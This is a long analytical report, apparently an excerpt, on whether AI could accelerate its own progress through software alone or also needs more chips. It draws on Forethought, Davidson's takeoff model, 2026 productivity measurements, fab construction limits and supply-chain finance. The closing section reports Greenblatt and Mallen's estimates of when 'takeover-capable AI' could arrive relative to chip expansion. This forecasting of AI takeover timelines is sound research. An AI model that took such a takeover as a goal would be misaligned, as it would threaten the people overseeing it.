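Forethought's other main argument is that low elasticities imply implausibly low ceilings on how much software progress could speed up. Forethought finds it hard to believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not speed it up at least tenfold, and also doubts that the ceiling is below thirtyfold. It therefore estimates an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, the ceiling has little effect until AI has increased research labour by several powers of ten. The argument is based on conversations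 with researchers about what abundant labour could do, so people who doubt that smarter researchers could get much more from each experiment have little reason to accept it.

Taking all this into account, Forethought gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could increase effective compute by a factor of 100,000 in less than a year. This outcome is much more demanding than the acceleration that Forethought considers 50 per cent likely.

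### Whether better algorithms need larger training runs

Chips could also hold back software if new algorithms work best in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues, who estimated that algorithmic progress has multiplied the efficiency of pre-training by about 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. Over four years, these rates compound to gains of about 39-fold and fivefold.

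Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that an improvement multiplies the value of compute by the same amount at any scale. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 doesn't change capability, because the training run is too small to make use of the better algorithms. Doubling T to 20 then raises capability to 400. If capability works this way, AI researchers could invent excellent algorithms and still have to wait for new chips to benefit from them.

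The real relationship is probably less extreme. Training a model to GPT-2's 2019 level now takes about 700 times less compute, an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year, though at what is now a small scale. But a software explosion requires building a better model with the same compute, which is different from matching an old model with less.

Past software progress may also have favoured large models because developers were planning for them. A company that expects to have ten times as many chips next year has little reason to look for algorithms suited to this year's supply. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for better ways to use small training runs, as university groups already do. Nobody knows how much they would find, but evidence from a period of rapid compute growth may understate what software can do without that growth.

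### How many AI workers today's chips could run

Even if AI could do all the research, a developer would need enough chips to run it. One way to estimate how many is to compare chips with the human brain. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the 20 million H100e in the world at the end of 2025 could perform about 2 × 10²².

Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. In a 2020 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith gave a range of roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second and judged that 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities. Forethought's figure for human learning is consistent with the middle of that range, since 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years comes to about 10²⁴ operations.

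| Operations per second to match one person | Workers on 20 million H100e |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 20 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 200,000 |

These figures assume that every AI chip in the world runs AI workers at full speed. In practice, chips often reach only a fraction of their peak speed, which would lower the figures in every row, but AI workers need no sleep or weekends, which would increase the work they did. The most important assumption is that someone has written software as efficient as the brain. The table therefore shows what the hardware might allow, but not when developers will know how to write such software.

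Another way to compare chips with people is to count how much text a language model can produce. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so an H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed could produce about 500 tokens a second. If a person thinks at about 10 tokens a second, one H100 can do the thinking of 50 people, compared with one person per chip using the middle value from the brain comparison.

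Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027 is close to the higher figure. Dean expected that in 2027 the leading developer could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, on 6 per cent of its compute. If the developer had 15 million H100e, that share would give each copy slightly less than one H100e. The forecast assumes chips designed to run models quickly, because ordinary AI chips are much less efficient at running a single fast copy than many slow ones.

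At the same rate, 6 per cent of the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could run about 100,000 such copies, which together would produce as much as 5 million people working at ordinary speed. Long tasks would reduce the number of copies, because each one has to keep its own context in the chip's scarce high-bandwidth memory. The calculation also assumes that a token from the AI is worth as much as a human thought, and achieving that would require better models. Running more copies may not make up for a lack of ability, as in Tadepalli's example of the students.

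Still, five million workers would be more than a thousand times the staff of a company with a few thousand researchers. At an elasticity of 0.71, they would speed up software progress about fivefold, and further copies would add almost nothing. Developers would therefore probably run short of chips for experiments well before they ran short of chips to run AI researchers.

### Measurements from 2026

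AI is doing more of the work inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. At Anthropic, engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

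It is harder to tell how much faster research is going. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported 1.4- to 2-fold gains. Both figures are self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think the first is very likely too high. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

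These findings can all be true at once. If labour makes up a third of research effort and the elasticity is 1, making every researcher four times as productive raises total research effort only 1.6-fold. At a lower elasticity, the gain would be smaller.

Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to test whether the loop can sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Judging by past models, doubling effective compute, through either chips or software, adds about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. At that return, the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research productivity, which is an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

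The best Claude model in their comparison scored 16 points higher than the one Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it doubled every 8 points, or rose about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

That conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. They use an estimate of threefold growth a year for pre-training, but also cite an estimate of tenfold for all software improvements combined. If the tenfold estimate is right and research inputs still triple each year, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1. The table below shows the recalculated strength of the loop, where 1 is the threshold at which the loop sustains itself.

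| Gain in productivity over the 16 points | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold for staff, who make up a third of research effort | 0.19 | 0.39 |

Only the most favourable combination passes the threshold, and it assumes the staff's own estimate is accurate and ignores limits on compute. But the table uses averages over more than a year, and the latest models may have added more per point than earlier ones. If productivity doubled over the latest four points alone, the loop would pass the threshold even with threefold algorithmic progress. Developers could largely settle this question by publishing how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents.

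An experiment by METR suggests one reason the loop may remain weak. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found some improvements very cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent. The agents' result comes from a single run, and people had already competed for years to speed up the code, so few easy gains may have been left.

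AI may also be much better at some parts of the work than at others. Suppose that two steps in training a model each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that step's compute to zero, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce bursts of fast progress that fade unless AI learns to improve the remaining steps.

A spurt in software progress may also do more for AI research than for the rest of the economy. Researchers can check quickly whether a program runs faster or a model scores higher, so AI can practise these tasks many times, but much other work has no such test. AI could therefore improve very quickly at making AI training more efficient without becoming good at the much wider range of work that transformative AI has to do.

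A loop below the threshold would still increase the value of new chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop of strength s multiplies the software progress that comes from adding people and chips to research by 1 ÷ (1 − s). Software would improve 2.3 times as fast, in logarithmic terms, with a loop of strength 0.56 as it would without one, but only 1.2 times as fast with a loop of strength 0.19. In either case, software progress would gradually slow if developers stopped adding chips and people.

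## Whether AI could speed up chip design and manufacture

If better software on existing chips is not enough, AI might help supply more compute by helping engineers design better chips or helping companies make more of them. Existing fabs can start making some better designs within months, but making many more chips requires new fabs and machines, which take years to build.

### Better chips and more chips

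Forethought treats chip design and manufacture as two separate feedback loops. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The better chips run better AI, which designs still better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run the fabs, and also mine and transport the raw materials. The extra chips run AI that designs better robots, which build more fabs.

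Each turn of the chip-technology loop takes many months, because fabs have to adopt the new technology and then make enough chips to matter. The delay depends on what has changed, since a fab can often start on a new Nvidia design immediately, but a better EUV machine helps only after ASML has built it and a chipmaker has installed it. The production loop is slower, with each turn taking years.

| Loop | Main delay | Possible growth in effective compute | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Chance with the faster loops running too |
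|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip technology | Many months | A million-fold | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Years | 100,000-fold | 80% | 90% |

These are Forethought's rough guesses, and they assume that AI already does all the work in the loop and that regulation doesn't interfere. Forethought gives production high odds because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so the loop speeds up if the robots improve at all, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

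The present kind of chip is likely to deliver only a hundredfold of the million-fold gain in chip technology. The rest would require chips that approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At the recent 1.4-fold yearly improvement in computing power per dollar, even the first hundredfold would take about 14 years, so AI would have to make chip research several times faster to deliver it this decade. Energy limits production, and the 100,000-fold figure assumes that chips use only energy captured on Earth.

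Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip technology, and chip production last. Training data are harder to collect for chip technology than for software research, because chip engineers don't work at AI companies and pass on much of what they know without writing it down. Their tasks are also more varied, and they often need physical experiments to test ideas. Chip production also involves mining, construction and maintenance, which need advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

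This order applies to full automation, but AI could give partial help with all three much earlier. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, neither software nor chip technology accelerates by itself. AI progress then continues at about its 2020–2024 pace until the production loop speeds up, and AI far beyond human ability arrives only after a long industrial expansion.

### Hardware in Davidson's takeoff model

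Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy models what happens before AI can do everything. He estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. In his model, AI can do more tasks as the largest training run grows:

effective compute = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent on computing

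Hardware research improves the second factor, computing power per dollar. Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative hardware research has doubled computing power per dollar about five times, so computing power per dollar grows about five times as fast as the research total. It would double every 2.8 years if the total grew at 5 per cent a year, and every 0.8 years if the total grew at 17 per cent.

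Davidson expects research budgets to grow by 17 per cent a year once companies and governments recognise what AI is worth. Cumulative research spending would grow more slowly at first, because decades of past research make up most of it. He calculates that its growth would take about eight years to reach even 10 per cent a year.

AI can increase research effort much faster than bigger budgets can. If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies total effort by at least 1 ÷ (1 − x). With a huge number of AI workers, the multiplier could reach 1 ÷ (1 − x)³ on Davidson's central assumptions. Automating half the tasks would therefore multiply research effort by 2 to 8. He assumes that some tasks always need physical equipment, and his "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with today's equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold.

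He treats chip production much more simply, assuming that output doubles about every three years once demand is strong. He bases this assumption on comparisons in his full *Takeoff speeds report*.

| Comparison | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the semiconductor industry | 6–18% | 4–12 years |
| TSMC's revenue | 14–29% | 2.4–5 years |
| Munitions production in wartime | 20–45% | 1.5–3.5 years |
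| Number of fabs, if it doubles in the time one takes to build | 14–35% | 2–5 years |
| Davidson's assumption | 22% | 3.2 years |

The rates are compounded continuously, so 22 per cent means growth of about 25 per cent over a full year. That is faster than the 15 per cent Dean expected for fab capacity, but slower than the 41 per cent rise in TSMC's revenue over the past year, which partly reflects higher prices. None of the comparisons involves AI building fabs. In the model, AI affects the number of chips mainly by making the economy grow faster, which leaves more money to spend on them.

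The median simulation takes 2.9 years to go from 20 per cent to 100 per cent automation, though *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 3.6 years. Chip technology speeds up well before full automation. Five years before, computing power per dollar doubles every 2.7 years; two years before, every 1.2 years; and one year before, every 0.3 years.

A new fab takes three to five years to reach full output. If companies began planning one with AI's help at the 20 per cent mark, it would probably reach full output only after AI could do all cognitive work. The early hardware gains in Davidson's model are therefore plausible only if most of them come from designs that existing fabs can make. His central setting allows one year between a new design and its sale, which is an average across designs that do and do not need a new fab.

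The model also leaves out the time companies take to adopt AI. Davidson accepts that, because of such delays, full automation could arrive before weaker AI has had much effect on hardware.

Davidson's model assumes that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, so it applies a penalty to extra effort. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* argues that the penalty shouldn't apply when AI makes the same people work twice as fast, because no researchers have been added who could duplicate work. Removing the penalty in such cases would speed up hardware progress in the model. By contrast, *GATE* (2025), a later model from Epoch AI, adds a cost for expanding computing capacity quickly, which slows the growth of production.

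*Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective*, an essay written for an Open Philanthropy contest, objects that the chip industry has used its own products to design better ones for decades, and although it has outgrown the world economy, its growth has not kept accelerating. The essay adds that a shortage of ideas does not limit an industry at this scale, and that specialised equipment is hard to redeploy. But it acknowledges that AI, unlike earlier design software, might replace engineers and not just assist them, in which case past growth is a poor guide.

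### What AI does in chip-making now

Engineers already use AI at several stages, but independent measurements of its benefits are rare. The best-known dispute is about layout, the placing of a circuit's blocks on the chip. In 2021 Google researchers reported in the journal Nature that their AI could place the blocks in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. A group at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt the system and reported in 2023 that commercial software and an older search method usually did better. Google's researchers replied that the group had skipped the system's preliminary training and given it too little computing power.

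Other results are company claims. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, and that the simplified circuit had passed the usual correctness checks. Nvidia said in 2023 that its software could calculate lithography masks about 40 times as fast as before. Most of that gain came from running the calculation on Nvidia's chips instead of ordinary processors, so it is weak evidence about what AI can do. Faster mask calculations also don't shorten the time a wafer spends in the fab.

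In fabs, chipmakers use image recognition and, more recently, language models to find defects and trace their causes. An engineer who builds such systems for Samsung in the United States describes the work in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. Chipmakers treat their yields as trade secrets, so outsiders can't tell how much these tools have raised output.

### Which steps AI could shorten

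The Samsung engineer estimates that an AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would make chip production grow 20 to 30 per cent faster over the next two to three years. An industry forecast puts growth in leading-edge capacity at 14 per cent a year, and the speed-up would raise this to 16.8 to 18.2 per cent. After five years at that rate, capacity would be 2.2 to 2.3 times its starting level instead of 1.9 times. Greenblatt and Mallen's massive compute automation requires more than ten times the trend.

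The engineer calls this figure a guess, and the article has other weaknesses. An AI model helped with much of the research and writing, and the article sometimes gives ASML's yearly output of EUV machines as its quarterly output. The description of yield work is more reliable because it draws on more than three years in the job.

The table divides the main steps by what limits them, using the engineer's account and the construction times described earlier.

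| Step | What AI could do without robots | What needs skilled hands or robots | What takes time regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Most of the design and checking | Very little | Making and testing the first chips |
| Fab building | Plan the layout, order of work and deliveries | Pouring concrete, fitting pipes and machines | Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength |
| EUV machine | Plan production and diagnose faults | Polishing mirrors and assembling parts | Calibration and testing |
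| Qualifying the line and raising yield | Analyse defects and choose the next experiment | Repairing and adjusting machines | Each wafer takes months to pass through the fab |
| Normal production | Predict faults and prevent lost wafers | Maintenance | The process steps themselves |

AI could speed up chip design more than other stages of chip production, because design is done almost entirely on computers and the finished design can go to an existing fab. Design now takes a year or longer. The first chips would still take months to make, and fixing any error found in them would require making another batch.

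Yield is harder to improve quickly. A wafer goes through thousands of steps that affect one another in ways engineers don't fully understand, so a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. Some defects appear only when the fab runs at high volume, and sensors miss others. Engineers therefore have to make real wafers, study the failures, adjust the process and try again.

Suppose this takes five rounds, each with three months in the fab and one month of analysis, for a total of 20 months. If AI does the analysis instantly, the total falls only to 15 months. If AI also chooses experiments well enough to need only three rounds, it falls to nine. Fabs already run many experiments at once, so the real saving could be smaller, but in this example better choices help more than faster analysis. The biggest gain would come from a simulation accurate enough to replace most test wafers. The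 engineer thinks that would require an almost perfect model of physics at the atomic scale and doesn't expect it.

The engineer doubts that humanoid robots would add much either. Machines already move and process the wafers, so robots would mostly take over maintenance. Fabs would test them for months before trusting them, because fitting the wrong seal could ruin a lot of expensive work. People can also learn these jobs fairly quickly. Entry-level courses take 8 to 10 weeks, and full qualifications take about two years.

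That argument is convincing for a fab that is already running, but less so for building fabs and the machines inside them, where people still do much of the physical work. Robots could work around the clock on a construction site. They could also assemble more EUV machines at once, if suppliers could provide the parts.

The engineer names several developments that would weaken the sceptical case. One is ASML increasing its output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years, which would suggest that poor organisation had limited output more than physics had. ASML plans only a 1.7-fold increase by 2028, but most of it comes from better use of existing buildings. This shows that output is limited partly by planning, which AI could do.

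Even if AI cut the time needed for every stage by a third, the well-planned fab project in the earlier example would still take 3.7 years, down from 5.5.

### Tacit knowledge and AI-directed workers

Many skills in this supply chain belong to a small number of people, such as the specialists who make mirrors for EUV machines. An AI trained on text would know little about how an experienced technician polishes a mirror or recognises a machine that is about to fail. Even if AI made ASML's own engineers ten times as productive, a single supplier that could not keep up would still delay the finished machines.

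*The industrial explosion* argues that AI can improve physical work without robots by directing people. Most workers are much less productive than the best ones. An AI that watched a task through a camera could tell a new technician what to do next and catch mistakes immediately. The essay argues that AI-directed labour could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. It also predicts that this will happen before robots can run factories by themselves, because it depends only on advances in AI's thinking.

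This could ease shortages of trained people quite quickly, including at specialised suppliers. But a tenfold gain for the whole economy doesn't imply a tenfold gain for chips. The best fabs already employ very good engineers and use their machines almost all the time, so they have less room to improve than an average workplace. The AI would also have to learn the skill before it could teach it, so suppliers would have to let it watch their most closely guarded work.

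People disagree about how fast AI could learn such work. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, the host asks whether AI that had automated its own research would soon be good enough to join TSMC and learn to do process engineering better than its staff. Greenblatt expects AI to fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031, and thinks AI that can outperform people at any job would probably follow within a year. If he is right, tacit knowledge would only briefly delay the automation of chip engineering, though the AI would still have to wait for test wafers.

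Readers of *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an online essay, argued about whether labour holds back chip production. One pointed out that labour makes up only 20 to 30 per cent of the cost of a modern fab. Another answered that a small share doesn't prove that labour is unimportant. In the Cobb-Douglas model, a standard one in economics, labour's share of the cost stays the same however abundant labour becomes.

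In the same model, if labour's share is 25 per cent and the number of machines is fixed, output rises with the fourth root of labour. Ten times the labour gives only 1.8 times the output, and a tenfold rise in output takes 10,000 times the labour. Even these figures are optimistic, because labour is probably harder to substitute for machines in a fab than the model assumes. To raise output much, AI labour would therefore have to make more machines as well as work the existing ones harder.

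### How fast automated production could grow

If robots and AI could do all the work in the economy, they could also make more machines. *AI industrial takeoff*, a 2026 analysis, uses American data on what each of 398 industries buys from the others to calculate how quickly such an economy could reproduce its factories and equipment. With present technology and nearly all output reinvested, the economy could double in about a year.

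This is a maximum for an economy that has already reorganised around heavy industry. *The AI industrial explosion*, a sequel, estimates that if 13 per cent of output went into the automated sector at the start, the first doubling would take about five years. The original also assumes that round-the-clock crews could build factories in three to six months. That may be possible for a car plant, but fabs take several times as long, and each needs machines that only a few companies can make.

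A commenter on the first part thought that leading-edge chips might therefore limit the whole expansion. The author replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, and that an industry with long lead times can compensate by building more at once. The commenter doubted that money could expand such a complex industry that much, though the shortage might appear only after several doublings.

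The author's answer works in principle, but the amount of construction it requires grows very quickly with the lead time. If output doubles every year and a fab takes L years to build, companies must have 2^L − 1 times the present capacity under construction. That is equal to present capacity for a one-year lead time, seven times present capacity for three years, and 31 times for five. At Davidson's growth rate of 25 per cent a year, a three-year lead time requires only about as much capacity under construction as already exists.

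For chip production to double every year, AI and robots would therefore have to greatly shorten construction, or companies would have to start building several times today's capacity, years before they needed it. Every new fab would also need EUV machines, so ASML and its suppliers would have to grow just as quickly and start earlier.

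## Who pays for new fabs, and which comes first

Fabs take years to build, so someone has to pay for them long before they produce chips. Several companies stand between the people who pay for AI and the companies that build fabs, and each makes its own guess about how long the demand will last. Their caution delays new fabs, which makes it more likely that transformative AI will arrive before chip supply expands greatly.

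### How AI revenue reaches the fabs

A developer such as Anthropic rents most of its compute from cloud companies, which build the data centres and order the chips. Nvidia or another chip designer then commits to buying wafers, packaging and memory. TSMC and the memory makers decide whether to add capacity, and if they do, they order machines from ASML and other toolmakers.

In March 2026, Patel expected Anthropic's yearly revenue to rise by about $60 billion over the next ten months. Using the profit margins last reported in the press, he estimated that supporting this growth would take about $40 billion of compute a year. A gigawatt of compute rents for about $10 billion a year, so Anthropic would need another 4 gigawatts. The table extends his calculation to the fabs, using his other figures and Epoch AI's estimate of $20,000 for an N3 wafer.

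| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Customers pay Anthropic | $60 billion a year |
| Anthropic pays cloud companies | $40 billion a year |
| Cloud companies build 4 gigawatts of data centres | $200 billion, once |
| TSMC sells 220,000 N3 wafers for the chips | $4.4 billion, once |
| TSMC and memory makers use 14 EUV machines for a year | $4.8 billion to buy, usable for about ten years |

TSMC's N3 wafers account for only about 2 per cent of the cost of the data centres. A data-centre boom is therefore a much smaller opportunity for TSMC than for a cloud company, and TSMC has to make a longer commitment to take advantage of it.

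### Why suppliers plan for less than their customers want

Caution about buying compute starts with the AI developers. According to Patel, Anthropic signed for less compute than it thought it could use because it feared bankruptcy if its revenue grew later than expected. When revenue grew faster than expected, it had to look for compute at short notice. Patel had seen AI companies sign two- and three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, although the chips cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years.

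OpenAI signed much larger deals, but cloud companies then doubted that it could pay. Patel says they refused to sign more for about four months, until OpenAI raised $110 billion.

Google also underestimated demand. In the third quarter of 2025 it raised its planned TPU production several times within six weeks, and had to explain the increase to TSMC. Patel thinks much of the increase was for Anthropic, which had seen the demand coming before Google did. He says he inferred this account from wafer orders and data-centre contracts.

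Suppliers further down the chain often tell Patel's company that its forecasts are far too high. When a forecast proves right, he says, they tell him the next year's is too high.

Small amounts of doubt at each step of the supply chain add up. Suppose a developer wants a certain increase in compute, and the cloud company, the chip designer, the chipmaker and the toolmaker each plan for 80 per cent of the increase their customer asks for. The toolmaker then plans for only 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, of what the developer wanted. Customers can offset some of this by asking for more than they need, but suppliers plan for less than customers ask for partly because they know this happens.

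Suppliers at the bottom of the chain also face a much less stable market. Developers use the whole stock of chips, while chipmakers earn money only from additions to it. Toolmakers sell mainly when those additions are growing. In the following example, owners retire no chips and chip performance stays the same.

| Year | Compute in use | Chips sold during the year | Increase in yearly fab capacity |
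|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

Compute doubles each year until year 3 and then grows by 20 units a year. AI companies still see their compute double between year 3 and year 5, but chip sales stop growing, so chipmakers need no more fabs. A toolmaker that had expanded to supply ten units of new capacity a year could then sell only replacements and upgrades.

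Makers of gas turbines have been through such a reversal, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout* by Dwarkesh Patel and Dean (2025). (Dwarkesh Patel is the podcaster who interviewed the Patel quoted above.) In the early 2000s, electricity demand seemed about to soar, so companies such as GE and Siemens expanded their factories. Demand then collapsed, and the excess capacity nearly bankrupted them. Dwarkesh Patel and Dean argue that, at normal profit margins, a factory for data-centre equipment is worth building only if demand lasts for 10 to 30 years.

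### What firm orders and prepayments change

A customer can make expansion safer by taking on some of the risk. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion and earns $2 billion a year after running costs. If demand lasts 20 years, the owner earns $40 billion, for a profit of $20 billion. If demand collapses after four years, the owner earns only $8 billion and loses $12 billion. Ignoring interest, the factory is worth building only if the owner thinks the chance of lasting demand is at least 37.5 per cent.

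Now suppose a customer makes a nonrefundable advance payment of $12 billion for products it would receive in later years. The owner then breaks even if demand collapses and still makes the full profit if demand lasts, so the owner can build the factory without believing the customer's forecast.

Nvidia has used such commitments to get ahead of its rivals. In March, Patel put Nvidia's long-term contracts at $90 billion and said the company was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers. AI developers make similar commitments to cloud companies. More than 98 per cent of CoreWeave's compute is on contracts longer than three years, so a brief fall in demand would hurt it less, provided its customers could still pay.

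A three-year commitment covers only part of a fab's life. It gives TSMC good reason to fill an existing fab, but a new fab might not reach full output until the contract was nearly over. To get many more fabs built, customers would need to sign for longer, pay for part of the construction or accept much higher prices.

*Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates how much capital investment higher gas turbine prices could fund. The three largest makers expected to sell about 100 gigawatts of turbines for $100 billion over five years, while their companies together spent about $5 billion a year on all capital investment. If cloud companies paid twice as much for the turbines, the extra $100 billion would cover that investment for 20 years. Power generation is about 7 per cent of the cost of a data centre, so the buyers could afford the higher price.

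The same approach could work for chip-making, but the companies that control fab capacity have been slow to raise prices. Patel said in March that memory makers were charging far more, while TSMC wasn't raising its prices. He also said ASML had never raised a machine's price by more than the machine had improved. Much of the profit from the shortage has therefore gone to Nvidia and the memory makers, and TSMC and ASML have had less incentive to expand.

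### How cheap fabs are beside AI spending

The companies at the top of the chain could easily pay for more fabs. Over ten years, $1.2 billion of EUV machines could supply the chips for ten one-gigawatt data centres, together worth $500 billion. The machines would cost about 0.24 per cent of that amount.

Nvidia made a profit of about $100 billion in 2025, roughly as much as TSMC had spent on capital investment in three years. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calls this gap a "fab CapEx overhang" (CapEx is capital expenditure). TSMC had spent about $150 billion over the previous five years, enough to build its 5- and 3-nanometre capacity and the packaging lines for AI chips. If that investment loses its value over five years and Nvidia used a fifth of the capacity, Nvidia used about $6 billion of TSMC's investment to generate $200 billion of revenue in a single year.

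That last comparison understates the cost of chip production because it leaves out memory, materials, staff and chip design. It also compares money Nvidia already has with money TSMC must risk on future demand. Still, it shows that lack of funds isn't what prevents companies from building fabs. Nvidia could subsidise an entire new generation of fabs, though Dwarkesh Patel and Dean didn't expect it to do so directly.

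### AI revenue and capital spending in 2026

AI revenue has grown a great deal since then. OpenAI and Anthropic were on track to earn about $20 billion between them in 2025. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI alone was close to $70 billion a year (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Reuters reported that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and both figures scale up recent revenue to a full year, so neither company had earned that much in the past 12 months.

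As of their first-quarter results, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have since raised their plans. Nvidia had revenue of $96.2 billion in the three months to late July, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026).

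| Company | Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Annualised revenue, September | Nearly $70 billion | Unaudited, from unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | Annualised revenue, July | Over $65 billion | Unaudited, from an unnamed source |
| Four cloud companies | Capital spending, 2026 | About $725 billion | Company plans, since raised |
| Nvidia | Revenue, May to July | $96.2 billion | Company's quarterly report, unaudited |
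| TSMC | Capital spending, 2026 | $60 billion to $64 billion | Company plan |

If OpenAI and Anthropic kept earning a combined $135 billion a year for five years, they would take in $675 billion, slightly less than the four cloud companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. The cloud companies have other customers and businesses, so they don't need to recover all of that spending from these two. But they are clearly spending this much because they expect AI revenue to keep growing quickly.

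TSMC is spending about a twelfth as much as the four cloud companies. Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter nearly matched the $101 billion TSMC invested from 2023 to 2025.

### The exchange about massive compute automation

Greenblatt and Mallen posted their argument on Greenblatt's page on the forum LessWrong, probably in early 2025, since the discussion treats DeepSeek's V3 model as recent. They asked whether a developer could build takeover-capable AI without first using AI to raise chip production to more than ten times its trend.

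They thought there was about a 75 per cent chance that takeover-capable AI could come before AI greatly expands chip production, provided that AI outperforms top human experts before 2040. They put the chance that it actually will come first at about 60 per cent, which is lower because AI might greatly expand chip production first even if it didn't need to. If both estimates assume the same condition, takeover-capable AI comes first in 80 per cent of the cases where it can. They expected this share to be high because expanding chip production is slow and difficult.

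In the discussion below the post, Greenblatt put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at roughly 50 per cent, defining it as one that gains more than a factor of 500 above trend. A reader who checked his calculation found a mistake. Greenblatt had assumed that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year while compute grows fourfold and useful labour 1.6-fold. He had also guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times as slowly, which gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labour 0.6. The reader's corrected formula is

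strength of the loop = 0.6 × ln 3.5 ÷ (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) ≈ 0.9

The loop sustains itself if the result is above 1, so these numbers fall just short. But Greenblatt had also come to think that doubling algorithmic efficiency has about the same effect as quadrupling AI labour, because better algorithms make AI more capable as well as cheaper to run. That would double the result to 1.8. The estimate of 50 per cent therefore depends heavily on how much useful labour better algorithms are assumed to add, which nobody has measured well.

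The other 25 percentage points have to come from other scenarios. AI might speed up software progress once without starting an explosion, researchers might find a major new method, or developers might need only the chips that existing fabs can make. Greenblatt and Mallen pointed out that TSMC's revenue was only about $100 billion a year, so AI companies could afford to take over its capacity long before they could pay for many more fabs. A developer with weak competitors might also get there slowly.

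A commenter doubted that better software would be enough. They argued that AI had progressed through more chips, more spending and better algorithms together, and that chip production had always grown more slowly than algorithms improved. If this slower growth had already shaped the historical trend, the commenter saw no reason to expect software to pull ahead later.

Greenblatt replied that slow growth in chip production had not yet held AI companies back, because they had been taking a rising share of the chips produced. He thought AI used about a fifth of TSMC's output and, if the trend continued, would need more than TSMC's entire output by 2027. That forecast now looks too early for leading-edge wafers as a whole, but close to right for N3.

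He also described how takeover-capable AI might arrive before 2030 without many more fabs. Each leading developer would keep tripling its hardware spending, and a one-time gain of up to tenfold from buying or merging with others would sustain that growth for about two more years. Algorithms would keep improving three- or fourfold a year. After about 2030, he thought, either developers' spending would have to slow or TSMC would have to grow much faster than its trend.

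The commenter then pointed out that Greenblatt and Mallen seemed to associate a large chip expansion with a later date for takeover-capable AI, even though more chips should bring it sooner. Greenblatt answered that if such AI took until 2040, chipmakers might have time to build many more fabs. If progress stalled for years and resumed only near 2040, AI revenue during the slow period might pay for a tenfold expansion, but he thought that expansion would require AI to create far more than $1 trillion a year of economic value. He doubted that AI would create that much value long before it became takeover-capable.

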